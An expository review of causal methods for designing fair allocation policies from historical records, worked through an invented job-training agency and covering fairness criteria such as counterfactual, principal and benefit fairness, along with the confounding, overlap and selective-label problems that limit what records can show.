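# Designing fair decision policies from historical data: causal methods and their limits

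## The decision problem and the causal terms it needs

Fair policy learning, a field between statistics, economics and machine learning, deals with rules for handing out things such as loans, training places and medical care. A *policy* here is a rule that takes a person's recorded characteristics and gives the action to take or the probability of taking it. The designer often has no experiment to learn from, only an organisation's files on whom it dealt with, what it did and how things turned out. From these, the designer tries to find a rule that brings about good outcomes and does not depend unfairly on a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex.

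Research on fairness in machine learning started with predictions, such as scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and most of its best-known criteria are conditions on such scores. A policy adds a difficulty, because the action changes the outcome that the score predicts. Reasoning about that change requires terms from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if someone acted differently.

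### Predicting an outcome and changing it

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two cases to distinguish decisions that need only a forecast from those that require estimating cause and effect. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain and everyone already knows what it does in either weather. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to estimate its effect, because a forecast of how ill the patient will become doesn't show whether the drug would help.

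Public agencies often need to know how much a service will help each person, but instead predict how each person will fare. A United States programme for people on unemployment insurance scores claimants on how long they will probably stay on benefits, and requires those with high scores to attend employment and training services. A 2003 evaluation, which Liu and colleagues revisit, found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still have a good moral reason to serve the people with the bleakest prospects first, but an accurate forecast does not show that the services will help those people most.

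College admissions show a second difference between prediction and policy. A system that predicts admissions fairly would reproduce the college's past choices, subject to some condition on how it treats each group. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that would instead admit the students whose admission leads to the best academic or economic results later. The policy's designers can then use past choices as evidence about the effects of admission without having to treat those choices as correct.

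### An invented job-training agency

The following example is invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agency has 500 training places and 1,000 applicants, 500 from a better-off group and 500 from a worse-off group. Group membership is the sensitive attribute. The agency also records whether each applicant is highly or less qualified.

| Group | Qualification | People | Chance of a job without training | Chance of a job with training | Gain |
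|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | High | 300 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Better-off | Low | 200 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Worse-off | High | 200 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Worse-off | Low | 300 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

If the agency trains nobody, 260 of the 500 better-off applicants find jobs (52%), compared with 160 of the 500 worse-off applicants (32%). This 20-point gap arises because the worse-off group has fewer highly qualified people, and because its members are less likely to find jobs than better-off applicants with the same qualification.

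### The causal vocabulary

The agency's *historical data* are its records of people, past actions and later outcomes, gathered without an experiment. They cover who applied last year, which applicants its caseworkers sent to training, and who had a job a year later. The *baseline policy* is the way the agency chose those actions. It need not be a written rule. Several studies use Swiss records of people who were unemployed in 2003, when individual caseworkers decided who went into which programme. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluation sample in which the caseworkers had assigned about three quarters of people to no programme and 1.4% to computer courses.

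The *action space* is the set of actions the decision maker can take, fixed in advance. The invented agency can choose whether to train each applicant, up to a total of 500. It cannot change employers' prejudices or the bus timetable, so it can affect the gap in jobs only by choosing whom to train. Gultchin and colleagues build their method around this limit. In one of their examples, a company wants more job applications and a better demographic balance among applicants. It can choose where and how to recruit, but it cannot change which industries people prefer.

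A *potential outcome* is the outcome a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Each applicant to the agency has two, written Y(1) for her employment if trained and Y(0) for her employment if not. The agency sees only one of them, so it cannot tell whether a trained applicant who finds work would have found it anyway. The percentages in the table are averages of potential outcomes, so the agency would have to infer them.

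A *causal graph* is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. The agency's graph has arrows from group and qualification to training, because caseworkers took both into account, and arrows from all three to getting a job. A *mediator* lies on a path from a cause to its effect. If training gives people a certificate and employers hire them because of it, the certificate is a mediator. A *confounder* influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose caseworkers preferred highly qualified applicants, who also find jobs more easily without help. A plain comparison of trained and untrained people would then overstate the effect of training.

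The same variable can be both a mediator and a confounder. If growing up in a worse-off family lowers a person's qualification, then qualification mediates the effect of group on the caseworker's decision and confounds the effect of training on jobs. Separating the paths from group to decision matters for fairness because people may object to one path and accept another. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, give the example of a child-abuse hotline. They consider it clearly impermissible for a family's race to affect the screener's decision directly, but perhaps permissible for race to affect it through behaviour that actually predicts abuse.

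A quantity is *identified* when the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Suppose that last year the agency trained 100 of its 200 highly qualified worse-off applicants, and that 60 of the trained and 50 of the untrained found jobs. If caseworkers chose at random, the two groups would differ only by chance, and training would raise the employment rate by about 10 percentage points. If caseworkers chose the most motivated applicants, those 60 might all have found work without training, and its effect on them could be zero. The records are the same in both cases, so only an assumption about how caseworkers chose can determine which effect is correct.

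Causal estimates from historical data usually rely on three assumptions. The first is that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the action the person received, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The second is *overlap*, which means that each kind of person had some chance of receiving each action. The third is no *unmeasured confounding*, which means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Under these assumptions, the average of Y(1) for highly qualified worse-off applicants equals the average recorded outcome among those of them who received training. The records cannot confirm the third assumption, and a factor such as a caseworker's impression of an applicant's keenness typically goes unrecorded.

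### The value of a policy

The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if the organisation followed it. To compute it, take each kind of person, work out the outcome expected under each action, weight it by the probability that the policy takes that action, and average over the population:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,x}p(s,x)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s,x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s,x]$$

Here *s* is the sensitive attribute, *x* the other recorded characteristics and *p(s,x)* the share of the population with that combination. The designer chooses only one part of the formula, *π(a | s,x)*, which is the policy's probability of taking action *a* for such a person.

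Suppose the agency draws lots, so that everyone has a one-in-two chance of a place. A highly qualified better-off applicant then has a job with probability ½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75%. The other three kinds of applicant come to 45%, 55% and 30%, in the order of the table. Multiplying by the number of people in each row gives 225 + 90 + 110 + 90 = 515 jobs, a value of 51.5%. The same calculation covers any other way of filling the places:

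| How the agency fills its 500 places | Jobs in total | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained | 420 | 52% | 32% | 20 points |
| Lottery | 515 | 63% | 40% | 23 points |
| Highest risk of unemployment first | 500 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Largest gain from training first | 550 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

Ranking applicants by risk produces fewer jobs than choosing them at random, even if the forecast is perfect, because it fills every place with less qualified people and passes over the 300 applicants whom training helps most. It also leaves the smallest gap between the groups, while the rule that produces the most jobs leaves the largest. Other figures would give a different pattern, but this example shows that the people at highest risk may not be those who benefit most, and that maximizing jobs can widen the gap.

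The same kind of calculation is possible with real records once the expected outcomes have been estimated. In the Swiss data, where the outcome is months in employment over the following 31 months, Bearth and colleagues estimate the value of the caseworkers' own assignments at 14.5 months, and the value of sending each person to the programme with the highest estimated benefit at 18.2 months. The estimated improvement is large, but the second policy places 63% of people in computer courses, more than forty times the share the caseworkers sent there. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the action space, that the courses could grow that much and still work as well.

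The formula also works for one group at a time, which is how the two right-hand group columns of the table above were calculated. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, prove a version that forecasts each group's outcomes under a proposed policy before the policy is adopted. This version needs the three assumptions above and two more about the future: the actions must keep their past effects, and the mix of people arriving must stay the same. The assumption about effects could easily fail for job training. If a course helps people mainly by moving them ahead of others competing for the same vacancies, its effect shrinks as more people take it.

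### Why fairness rules for predictions do not carry over

The lottery gives both groups the same chance of a place, which many people would call fair, but the gap in jobs grows from 20 to 23 points because training adds an average of 22 points in the better-off group and 16 in the worse-off group. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, describe how this happens in practice. A programme may admit everyone on equal terms, but trouble with transport, childcare or money may still keep some participants from finishing it or benefiting from it. In the training data they analyse, one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely to secure an internship than another. A condition on who gets selected does not address such differences.

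Adjusting a risk score for fairness can harm the people it was meant to protect. Zezulka and Genin simulated a policy for about 32,000 people in the Swiss records. The policy ranked people by their predicted risk of long-term unemployment and, starting with the highest risk, gave each person the most effective programme that still had room. In the original data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The simulated policy cut the gap to 3.2 points with ordinary risk scores. The gap was 4.1 points when the scores were adjusted to identify the same share of future long-term unemployed among women as among men. The adjustment had lowered women's scores towards men's, so fewer women ranked high enough to get the most effective programmes.

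The rise from 3.9 to 4.1 is too small to rely on, especially because the simulation leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated effects. The contrast between the two kinds of score is more persuasive because it widens as places become less scarce. With programmes five times as large, the gap fell to 0.9 points under the ordinary scores but only to 3 under the adjusted ones. Zezulka and Genin argue that someone has to forecast how such an adjustment will affect outcomes before adopting it, not that these adjustments always do harm.

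Checking a score against recorded outcomes can also mislead. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. Judged by the recorded results, the model seems to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls, although it made no mistakes. A school that adjusted the model to remove this difference would make it less accurate. Coston and colleagues prove that equality between groups in recorded outcomes implies equality in potential outcomes only if a particular balance holds between past treatment and its effects, and they see no reason to expect that balance in general. In their experiments, a standard method for correcting inequality in recorded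 outcomes sometimes worsened inequality in potential outcomes.

Finally, decisions change the people who later apply again. A loan can pay for a course that leads to a better wage, or it can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models lending in which earlier decisions change applicants' scores. In this model, the best available compromise between profit and fairness on past data can turn out worse for the lender, and no fairer, than a policy that gave fairness more weight from the start. The result depends on how loans affect borrowers near the lender's break-even point. If the lender measures its losses by the accuracy of its decisions, those losses can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy and so easier to classify.

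### Where the problem arises

Employment services must decide whom to help first and with which programme. Zezulka and Genin contrast Flanders, which uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first, with an Austrian plan to concentrate support on those with middling prospects. Child-protection agencies in the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year, according to Coston and colleagues, and a call worker must decide for each one whether to investigate the family. An education authority that can fund extra courses at only some of its schools must choose which, knowing that funding one school may affect pupils at a neighbouring one. Judges decide before trial whether to release a defendant, attach conditions, set bail or order detention. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of the United States population lives where a risk assessment tool informs that decision.

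## Choosing what the policy should equalise

The agency with 500 training places could aim to give both groups the same number of places, the same gain in employment, or employment rates that are as close as possible. Many people would accept each of these aims as fair, but they lead to different policies. The table shows the policy that produces the most jobs under each aim. If the agency trained nobody, applicants would find 420 jobs and the gap between the groups' employment rates would be 20 points. Extra jobs are those beyond the 420.

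| Aim | Places (better-off / worse-off) | Extra jobs | Gap in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | 300 / 200 | 130 | 30 points |
| Equal training rates | 250 / 250 | 125 | 25 points |
| Equal average benefit | 200 / 300 | 120 | 20 points |
| Smallest gap | 0 / 500 | 80 | 4 points |

Equal training rates widen the gap from 20 to 25 points. The agency trains the 250 people in each group who gain most. In the better-off group these are highly qualified applicants, whose chance of a job rises by 30 points, while in the worse-off group they are less qualified applicants, whose chance rises by only 20. Training therefore creates 75 jobs in the better-off group and 50 in the worse-off group. Ignoring group membership can be worse. If the agency trains all 500 highly qualified applicants and nobody else, it treats people with the same qualification identically, but the gap grows to 34 points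 and only 110 extra people find work, compared with 125 under equal training rates.

Equal decisions still have some advantages. An organisation controls its decisions directly, and anyone can check from a list of names whether both groups were equally likely to get a place, without estimating the effect of training. Applicants may also feel entitled to an equal chance at a public service, whatever use they later make of it.

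Equal average benefit means 60 extra jobs in each group, so the gap stays at 20 points. This avoids worsening inequality but leaves in place a gap that may have an unjust cause. Giving every place to the worse-off group cuts the gap to 4 points, the smallest that any allocation of the places can achieve. Compared with equal average benefit, 60 fewer better-off applicants and 20 more worse-off applicants find jobs. Someone who supports this policy has to think that narrowing the gap justifies 40 fewer jobs overall.

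Bian and colleagues call equality in decisions *action fairness* and equality in the results *outcome fairness*. In their simplest version, both compare people from different groups who have the same recorded characteristics. An organisation can achieve action fairness by leaving the sensitive attribute out of its rule, but a policy that equalises outcomes may not exist. In Belgian motor insurance data, where the action is to label a customer low-risk or high-risk, a method that targeted only action fairness removed the difference in labels between men and women. However, it scored 0.40 on inequality in customer welfare, compared with 0.06 for a method that targeted outcomes. The size of that difference partly reflects the premiums, which Bian and colleagues generated and adjusted by gender because the data contained none. In their data on entrepreneurship training, both methods scored 0.02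 on outcome inequality, so targeting only action fairness doesn't always leave outcomes more unequal.

### Limits on how the attribute affects decisions

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causal criteria for fair decisions into two families. One limits the effect of the sensitive attribute on decisions, and the other limits how decisions relate to potential outcomes. The formulas below use the same letters as the formula for a policy's value. *s′* stands for a second value of the sensitive attribute *S*, and *A* = 1 stands for a training place.

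The best-known criterion in the first family is *counterfactual fairness*. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

$$P(A_{s'}=1\mid S=s,X=x)=P(A=1\mid S=s,X=x)$$

Here *A* with the subscript *s′* is the action the person would have received had their sensitive attribute been *s′*, with everything the attribute affects changed to match. Researchers disagree about whether such a statement has a clear meaning for race or sex. Bian and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an applicant called Nancy, who scored 59 on an admissions test and would have scored 50 had she been male. A rule based only on scores gives her the same chance of admission as a man who scored 59. Counterfactual fairness requires that she have the same chance as she would have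 had as a man with a score of 50.

Leaving the attribute out of the rule is therefore not enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race, even if it never records race. In a simple linear version, the insurer can remove this unfairness by including race in its model, which separates the preference for red cars linked to race from the preference linked to aggressiveness.

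The criterion also stops an organisation from passing on discrimination that happened elsewhere. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Even a perfect forecast of who will default is counterfactually unfair, because some of these borrowers would have had jobs and repaid their loans if they had belonged to another group. A lender that accepts this reasoning takes on part of the cost of the employers' prejudice.

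Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only characteristics that the sensitive attribute does not affect. If growing up in a worse-off family lowers a person's qualification, the agency has no such characteristic on record, and the simplest counterfactually fair rule is a lottery.

Coston and colleagues object that the criterion can deny help to people who need it because of discrimination. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Had she been a boy, she would not have needed a tutor and would not have been given one, so the criterion denies her one too. This objection is strong when help is given according to need, but weaker for college places or loans. There, past disadvantage usually makes an applicant look less deserving, so removing its effects works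 in the applicant's favour.

*Path-specific fairness* allows the attribute to affect decisions in some ways and not in others. The designer draws a causal graph and marks the set of paths, Π, along which influence is unacceptable. The criterion is

$$P(A_{\Pi,s'}=1\mid W=w)=P(A=1\mid W=w)$$

where the left-hand side uses the action a person would receive if the attribute changed to *s′* along the marked paths only, and *W* is the set of recorded characteristics on which the designer compares people. If Π contains every path from the attribute to the decision and *W* contains every recorded characteristic, the result is counterfactual fairness.

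Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation, and both opportunities and preparation affect the test score. Suppose the college accepts differences in preparation but objects to the direct path from opportunities to the score, which may reflect access to test coaching. To check its admission rule, the college would work out the opportunities each applicant would have had as a member of another race, recompute her score from those opportunities and her actual preparation, and apply the rule to that score and her actual race. The rule is fair if these changes leave the admission rate the same.

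Another college might take the opposite view of some paths, allowing race to affect admission directly as part of an affirmative action policy but blocking its influence through a culturally biased test. The agency faces the same kind of choice about qualification. If it accepts qualification as a fair reason for giving someone a place and blocks only the direct effect of group, training all the highly qualified applicants satisfies the criterion, although it produces the 34-point gap.

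### Limits on how decisions relate to potential outcomes

Criteria in the second family never ask what would have happened had a person belonged to another group. They ask what would happen to the person under a different decision, and then compare groups of people who are alike in that respect. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal treatment of people who would have the same outcome if they received the action:

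$$P(A=1\mid Y(1)=y,S=s)=P(A=1\mid Y(1)=y,S=s')\quad\text{for }y=0,1$$

For the agency, this means that among applicants who would have a job after training, the two groups must have the same chance of a place. The same must hold among applicants who would still be unemployed. The policy with equal training rates fails this test. It gives places to 225 of the 370 better-off applicants who would have a job after training (61%), but to 100 of the 240 in the worse-off group (42%).

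Most of those 370 people would have found work anyway, so conditioning on the outcome after training may protect people who don't need the place. Coston and colleagues, who proposed the criterion for risk scores, condition on the outcome under the baseline action, usually no intervention. For the agency, this means comparing applicants who would be unemployed without training. By this measure, the same policy looks biased in the other direction, because it trains 42% of these applicants in the better-off group and 59% in the worse-off group. An auditor could therefore accuse the policy of favouring either group, depending on which potential outcome they condition on.

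*Counterfactual predictive parity* looks at the people whom the policy leaves out:

$$P(Y(1)=1\mid A=0,S=s)=P(Y(1)=1\mid A=0,S=s')$$

One criterion requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have succeeded if accepted be the same in each group. If the rejected members of one group would have succeeded much more often, the organisation may have held that group to a higher standard. But the shares can also differ because the groups have different chances of success. When the agency selects applicants by lottery, 74% of the better-off applicants it rejects would have had a job after training, compared with 48% of the worse-off. The lottery therefore fails this criterion even though it holds neither group to a higher standard. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that random selection does satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific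 fairness.

*Principal fairness* takes both potential outcomes into account. Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the idea that a decision maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in similar ways. For an outcome such as having a job, there are four kinds of people. Some would have a job either way, some would have none either way, some would have one only if trained, and some would have one only if not trained. Statisticians call these groups *principal strata*. Principal fairness requires the same chance of the action within each of them, whatever the sensitive attribute:

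$$P(A=1\mid Y(0),Y(1),S=s)=P(A=1\mid Y(0),Y(1),S=s')$$

A weaker version, conditional principal fairness, compares only people who also share chosen recorded characteristics.

The people who matter most to the agency are those who would have a job only if trained. If training never prevents anyone from having a job, there are 110 of them in the better-off group and 80 in the worse-off group. The policy that produces the most jobs trains 90 of the 110 (82%) and 40 of the 80 (50%), so it is far from fair by this standard. Training both groups at the same overall rate comes closer, reaching 68% and 63% of these people.

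These figures depend on the assumption that training harms nobody. Among less qualified worse-off applicants, 20% would have a job without training and 40% with it. Training might help 20% and harm nobody, or it might help 40% and put the 20% who would have found work without it out of a job. Even an experiment would give the same figures in both cases, because it too reveals only one outcome per person. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, prove that neither historical nor experimental data can in general show whether a policy satisfies principal fairness. Assuming that the action harms nobody solves the problem, but they point out that this assumption is hard to defend for actions like surgery, which can kill.

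### Equal treatment at equal expected benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim also argue that principal fairness evaluates decisions using information the decision makers can't have. In their hypothetical example, each cancer patient has a severity score between 0 and 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of that score, for men and women alike. The men are more severely ill on average. The clinicians operate on everyone whose score is above one half, so they treat men and women with the same score identically. Yet they operate on seven in eight of the men whom surgery would save and only half of the women it would save. More of these women have low scores, and the clinicians can't distinguish them from the many other low-scoring patients whom surgery would not help.

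Their alternative is *benefit fairness*. The *benefit* is the average effect of the action on people with given recorded characteristics, Δ(*s*,*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *s*,*x*]. For an outcome such as survival, it equals the share of such people whom the action helps minus the share whom it harms. Under the usual causal assumptions, an organisation can estimate that difference without knowing either share. A policy satisfies benefit fairness if people with the same expected benefit are equally likely to receive the action, whatever their group:

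$$P(A=1\mid \Delta=\delta,S=s)=P(A=1\mid \Delta=\delta,S=s')\quad\text{for every }\delta$$

To build such a policy, the organisation ranks people by expected benefit and serves those at the top. If people with the same expected benefit are competing for the last places, it draws lots among them, with the same chance for each group. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other policy with the same number of places gives a better average outcome. An organisation that already maximises its results can therefore meet this criterion without worsening them.

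Plecko and Bareinboim describe benefit fairness as a minimal requirement. Despite its name, it does not require equal average benefit. The agency's most-jobs policy satisfies it even with a 30-point gap, and so do the policies with equal training rates and equal average benefit. The policy with the smallest gap fails because it trains all the highly qualified worse-off applicants and none of the less qualified better-off ones, although training adds 10 points for both groups. In the invented hospital, benefit fairness leads to surgery for 75% of men and 25% of women.

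Real decisions may still fall short of benefit fairness. Plecko and Bareinboim studied records of 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about a tenth of whom received mechanical ventilation. When they divided the patients into ten bands by estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to be ventilated in every band. A policy that satisfied benefit fairness while ventilating the same number of patients would reduce the difference between the sexes from about 2.2 to 0.9 percentage points. The pattern suggests bias, but it could also arise if doctors saw signs of need that aren't in the records.

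Benefit fairness uses patients' actual benefit from treatment, even when the reason one group benefits more may be unfair. In the hospital example, women have regular screening, so doctors find their cancers earlier, when surgery adds less to their chance of survival. If the clinicians consider this an unfair reason for operating on fewer women, they could use *causal benefit fairness*. They would estimate how much each woman would benefit if her illness were as advanced as it would have been had she been a man, and rank patients by that figure. Both sexes would then have surgery at the same rate. A less demanding option is to rank patients by their actual benefit but cap the difference in treatment rates. With a cap of 20 percentage points, the clinicians would operate on about 60% of men and 40% of women.

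### Whether the existing gap is legitimate

The criteria so far concern who receives an action, and a policy can satisfy any of them while leaving outcomes as unequal as before. A third kind of criterion, outside the two families, limits the outcomes themselves. Gultchin and colleagues propose two such constraints. The moderation-breaking constraint limits how far a policy's effect on outcomes differs between groups because of group membership, and the equal benefit constraint requires gains over the baseline policy to have the same distribution in every group. The choice between them depends largely on whether the designer thinks the existing gap in outcomes between groups is legitimate.

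Gultchin and colleagues consider the moderation-breaking constraint suitable when the gap is illegitimate. They recommend the equal benefit constraint when the current arrangements include differences worth keeping, and give the example of a tax system designed to favour working mothers. A government that redesigned the system to raise disposable income would not want to remove this advantage for the sake of equality between the sexes. They also recommend the constraint when the designer cannot change most of the gap. For example, younger users of a health app may respond better to any update, and the company may only want to avoid widening the difference between age groups.

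Equalising some outcomes may be wrong. Gultchin and colleagues contrast medical treatment with wealth. If the only choice is whether to give each patient a treatment, the aim, other things being equal, is to save as many lives as possible, and it isn't clear why differences in recovery between groups should change anyone's treatment. A patient who recovers is no worse off because patients in another group recover more often. Withholding treatment from the group that responds better would narrow the gap by letting people die, and would save nobody unless the treatment then went to someone else. With wealth, people also care about how much they have compared with others, because it affects what they can afford and how much influence they have. A society may reasonably accept a smaller total in return for a smaller gap.

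The hospital example shows the difficulty even when the treatment goes to someone else. Suppose the hospital can operate on half of all patients. Ranking them by actual benefit would save about 12.5 lives per 100 patients. Ranking them by adjusted benefit, so that men and women are treated at the same rate, would save about 11.6. Under the adjusted ranking, a man would need a severity score above 0.71 to have surgery, while a woman would need only 0.29. The clinicians would turn away a man with a score of 0.6, whose chance of survival would have risen by 20 points, and operate on a woman with a score of 0.3, whose chance would rise by 10. Earlier diagnosis has already helped the women, so it is hard to see how it could justify this. The case for an adjustment would be stronger if one group benefited less because doctors had neglected it, but more patients would still die.

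Jobs fall somewhere between recovery and wealth. A job is worth having however many other people have one, but a lasting gap in employment also leaves one group poorer and less influential than the other. How much the agency should give up to narrow the gap depends partly on where the gap comes from. If worse-off applicants had the same mix of qualifications as better-off ones, 38% of them would find work without training instead of 32%, and the gap would narrow from 20 points to 14. Those 14 points would remain because employers hire a smaller share of worse-off applicants at each level of qualification. Someone who thinks qualifications are a fair basis for hiring, and that the remaining difference reflects prejudice, would object only to the 14 points. Someone who thinks the worse-off group had poorer schools through no fault of its own would object to all 20.

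Gultchin and colleagues say that an algorithm should not settle such questions. Their method is meant to help the people who do settle them work out how much of a gap the available actions can remove, and how much of the total benefit they would have to give up to remove it.

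## Working out what the records can determine

The agency can check whether both groups received training at the same rate by counting names in its files. Most other criteria depend on things the files don't record, such as how an untrained applicant would have fared on a course, or what qualification she would have gained in a better-off family. The records cannot identify such a quantity if two different values of it would produce exactly the same files. More files would not show which value is correct, so the agency would need a further assumption to choose between them.

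Some of these problems would disappear if caseworkers kept better notes. Others would remain even after a perfect experiment.

### Confounding in past decisions

Among the agency's 300 less qualified worse-off applicants, training raises the chance of a job from 20% to 40%. Suppose half of these applicants are motivated. Their chance rises from 30% to 50%, and the others' rises from 10% to 30%, so training adds 20 percentage points for both groups. But caseworkers, who could sense motivation in an interview, trained 80% of the motivated applicants and 20% of the others, and they didn't record who was motivated.

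| Applicants | Trained | Of whom found jobs | Untrained | Of whom found jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (150) | 120 | 60 | 30 | 9 |
| Others (150) | 30 | 9 | 120 | 12 |
| All (300) | 150 | 69 (46%) | 150 | 21 (14%) |

The agency's files contain only the bottom row, in which training seems to add 32 points. The extra 12 points arise because most of the trained applicants were motivated and most of the untrained ones were not.

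An agency that believed the 32-point estimate would choose the wrong policy. Even if its other estimates were correct, it would put these applicants ahead of the highly qualified better-off ones, who gain 30 points. It would train all 300 of them and give the remaining 200 places to highly qualified better-off applicants. It would expect 156 extra jobs and get 120, which is 10 fewer than the best policy produces. It would also misjudge the policy's fairness, expecting 96 extra jobs in the worse-off group and 60 in the better-off group when each group would gain 60.

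If the files recorded motivation, the agency could correct the error. It would compare trained and untrained people separately among the motivated and the others, and then average the results according to how common each type is among all 300 applicants:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s,x]=\sum_{u}P(u\mid s,x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a,s,x,u]$$

Here *u* is motivation. The formula gives ½ × 50% + ½ × 30% = 40% with training and ½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20% without. The formula works only if *u* covers every factor that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcome, a condition called no unmeasured confounding.

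Every criterion that refers to outcomes or benefits depends on solving this problem. Coston and colleagues call the assumption untestable but consider it reasonable for child-protection calls, because the recorded variables capture most of the information call workers use. The assumption is harder to defend when decisions follow a face-to-face interview. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang suggest adjusting for the sensitive attribute even when it is unclear whether past decision makers used it, because this makes the assumption more plausible. An agency can make this adjustment and still leave the attribute out of its new rule.

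### Kinds of people who never received an action

Now suppose caseworkers had never trained a less qualified, better-off applicant. The files would show that 40% of these 200 people found work without training, but there would be no similar trained applicants to compare them with. As far as the agency could tell, their employment rate if trained could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The agency could still work out what some policies would achieve. The most-jobs policy trains the 300 highly qualified better-off applicants and 200 of the less qualified worse-off ones. It leaves the less qualified better-off applicants untrained, and the files show how such people do without training. The agency would therefore know that the policy creates 130 extra jobs, but not that this is the largest possible number, because training might help the people left out even more.

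Checking a policy against a fairness criterion can require more overlap than estimating the policy's value. Counterfactual equalized odds compares applicants who would have a job after training, including those whom the policy doesn't train. The better-off group would contain between 270 and 470 such applicants, depending on the missing figure. The policy trains 270 of them, so their chance of a training place could be from 57% to 100%, compared with 33% in the worse-off group. The agency could conclude that the policy fails the criterion, but not by how much.

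The overlap a criterion needs also depends on which outcomes it uses. Coston and colleagues compare people by how they would fare without an intervention, so each kind of person must have had some chance of not receiving it. Benefit fairness compares outcomes with and without the intervention, so each kind of person must also have had some chance of receiving it.

Unlike confounding, a lack of overlap is visible in the data. The agency can count how many people of each kind received each action, although the counts become very small once it distinguishes people by dozens of characteristics. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases in which the decision was nearly certain. The results then apply only to the people who remain, so an audit may miss unfairness in the most routine decisions.

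Avoiding confounding can reduce overlap. If caseworkers had followed a written formula based on recorded characteristics, the agency could be sure that no unrecorded impression had influenced their decisions. But applicants with the same recorded characteristics would all have received the same decision, so there would be no overlap. Caseworkers who use their own judgement create overlap but may also introduce confounding. Past decisions avoid both problems if they were made partly by chance, for example if the agency drew lots when a course was full.

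### Outcomes recorded for only some people

The agency knows whether each past applicant found a job, trained or not. But a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would commit an offence before trial only if it releases them. Outcomes that are observed only after one of the possible decisions are called *selective labels*.

If the agency followed up only the people it trained, it could still estimate everyone's chances after training, given overlap and no unmeasured confounding. It could then check counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity in the forms given above, which refer only to outcomes after training. It could not estimate the benefit of training, because it would never see an outcome without it. To check benefit fairness, equal average benefit or principal fairness, the agency would also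 need to find out what happened to the people it turned away.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a zero fairness gap between groups among accepted applicants, whose outcomes are on record, does not imply a zero gap among all applicants. For example, a lender could select applicants so that accepted borrowers in each group repay at the same rate, however much the groups as a whole differ. Another common measure, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts, cannot reveal a gap when calculated only among accepted applicants, because it is always 100% in both groups.

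Another shortcut is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as data. Valdrighi and colleagues work out the resulting error. For the gap between two groups in the share of people with a good outcome, they find

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1\varepsilon_1-r_0\varepsilon_0)$$

where *r* is the share of a group that the organisation rejected and *ε* is the average amount by which it overestimates the rejected people's chances.

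The motivation example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the agency recorded only that 46% of the less qualified worse-off applicants it trained found jobs, and assumed that the untrained half would have done equally well. In fact, only 51 of those 150, or 34%, would have found jobs after training, so the correct rate for all 300 applicants is 40%, not 46%. The corresponding rate for less qualified better-off applicants is 50%. If the agency estimates that rate correctly, it will calculate a gap of 4 points between the two groups when the true gap is 10.

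Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the measured gap and the error from the predictions are each below half of that limit. Since nobody can observe the error among rejected people, they estimate it from accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. This requires that acceptance depend only on recorded characteristics and that someone similar to each rejected person was accepted at some point. Their algorithm meets the second condition by accepting a wider range of applicants as it learns, which a designer who has only past records cannot do. On partly simulated data, the algorithm achieved about the same fairness and performance as a system with access to every outcome.

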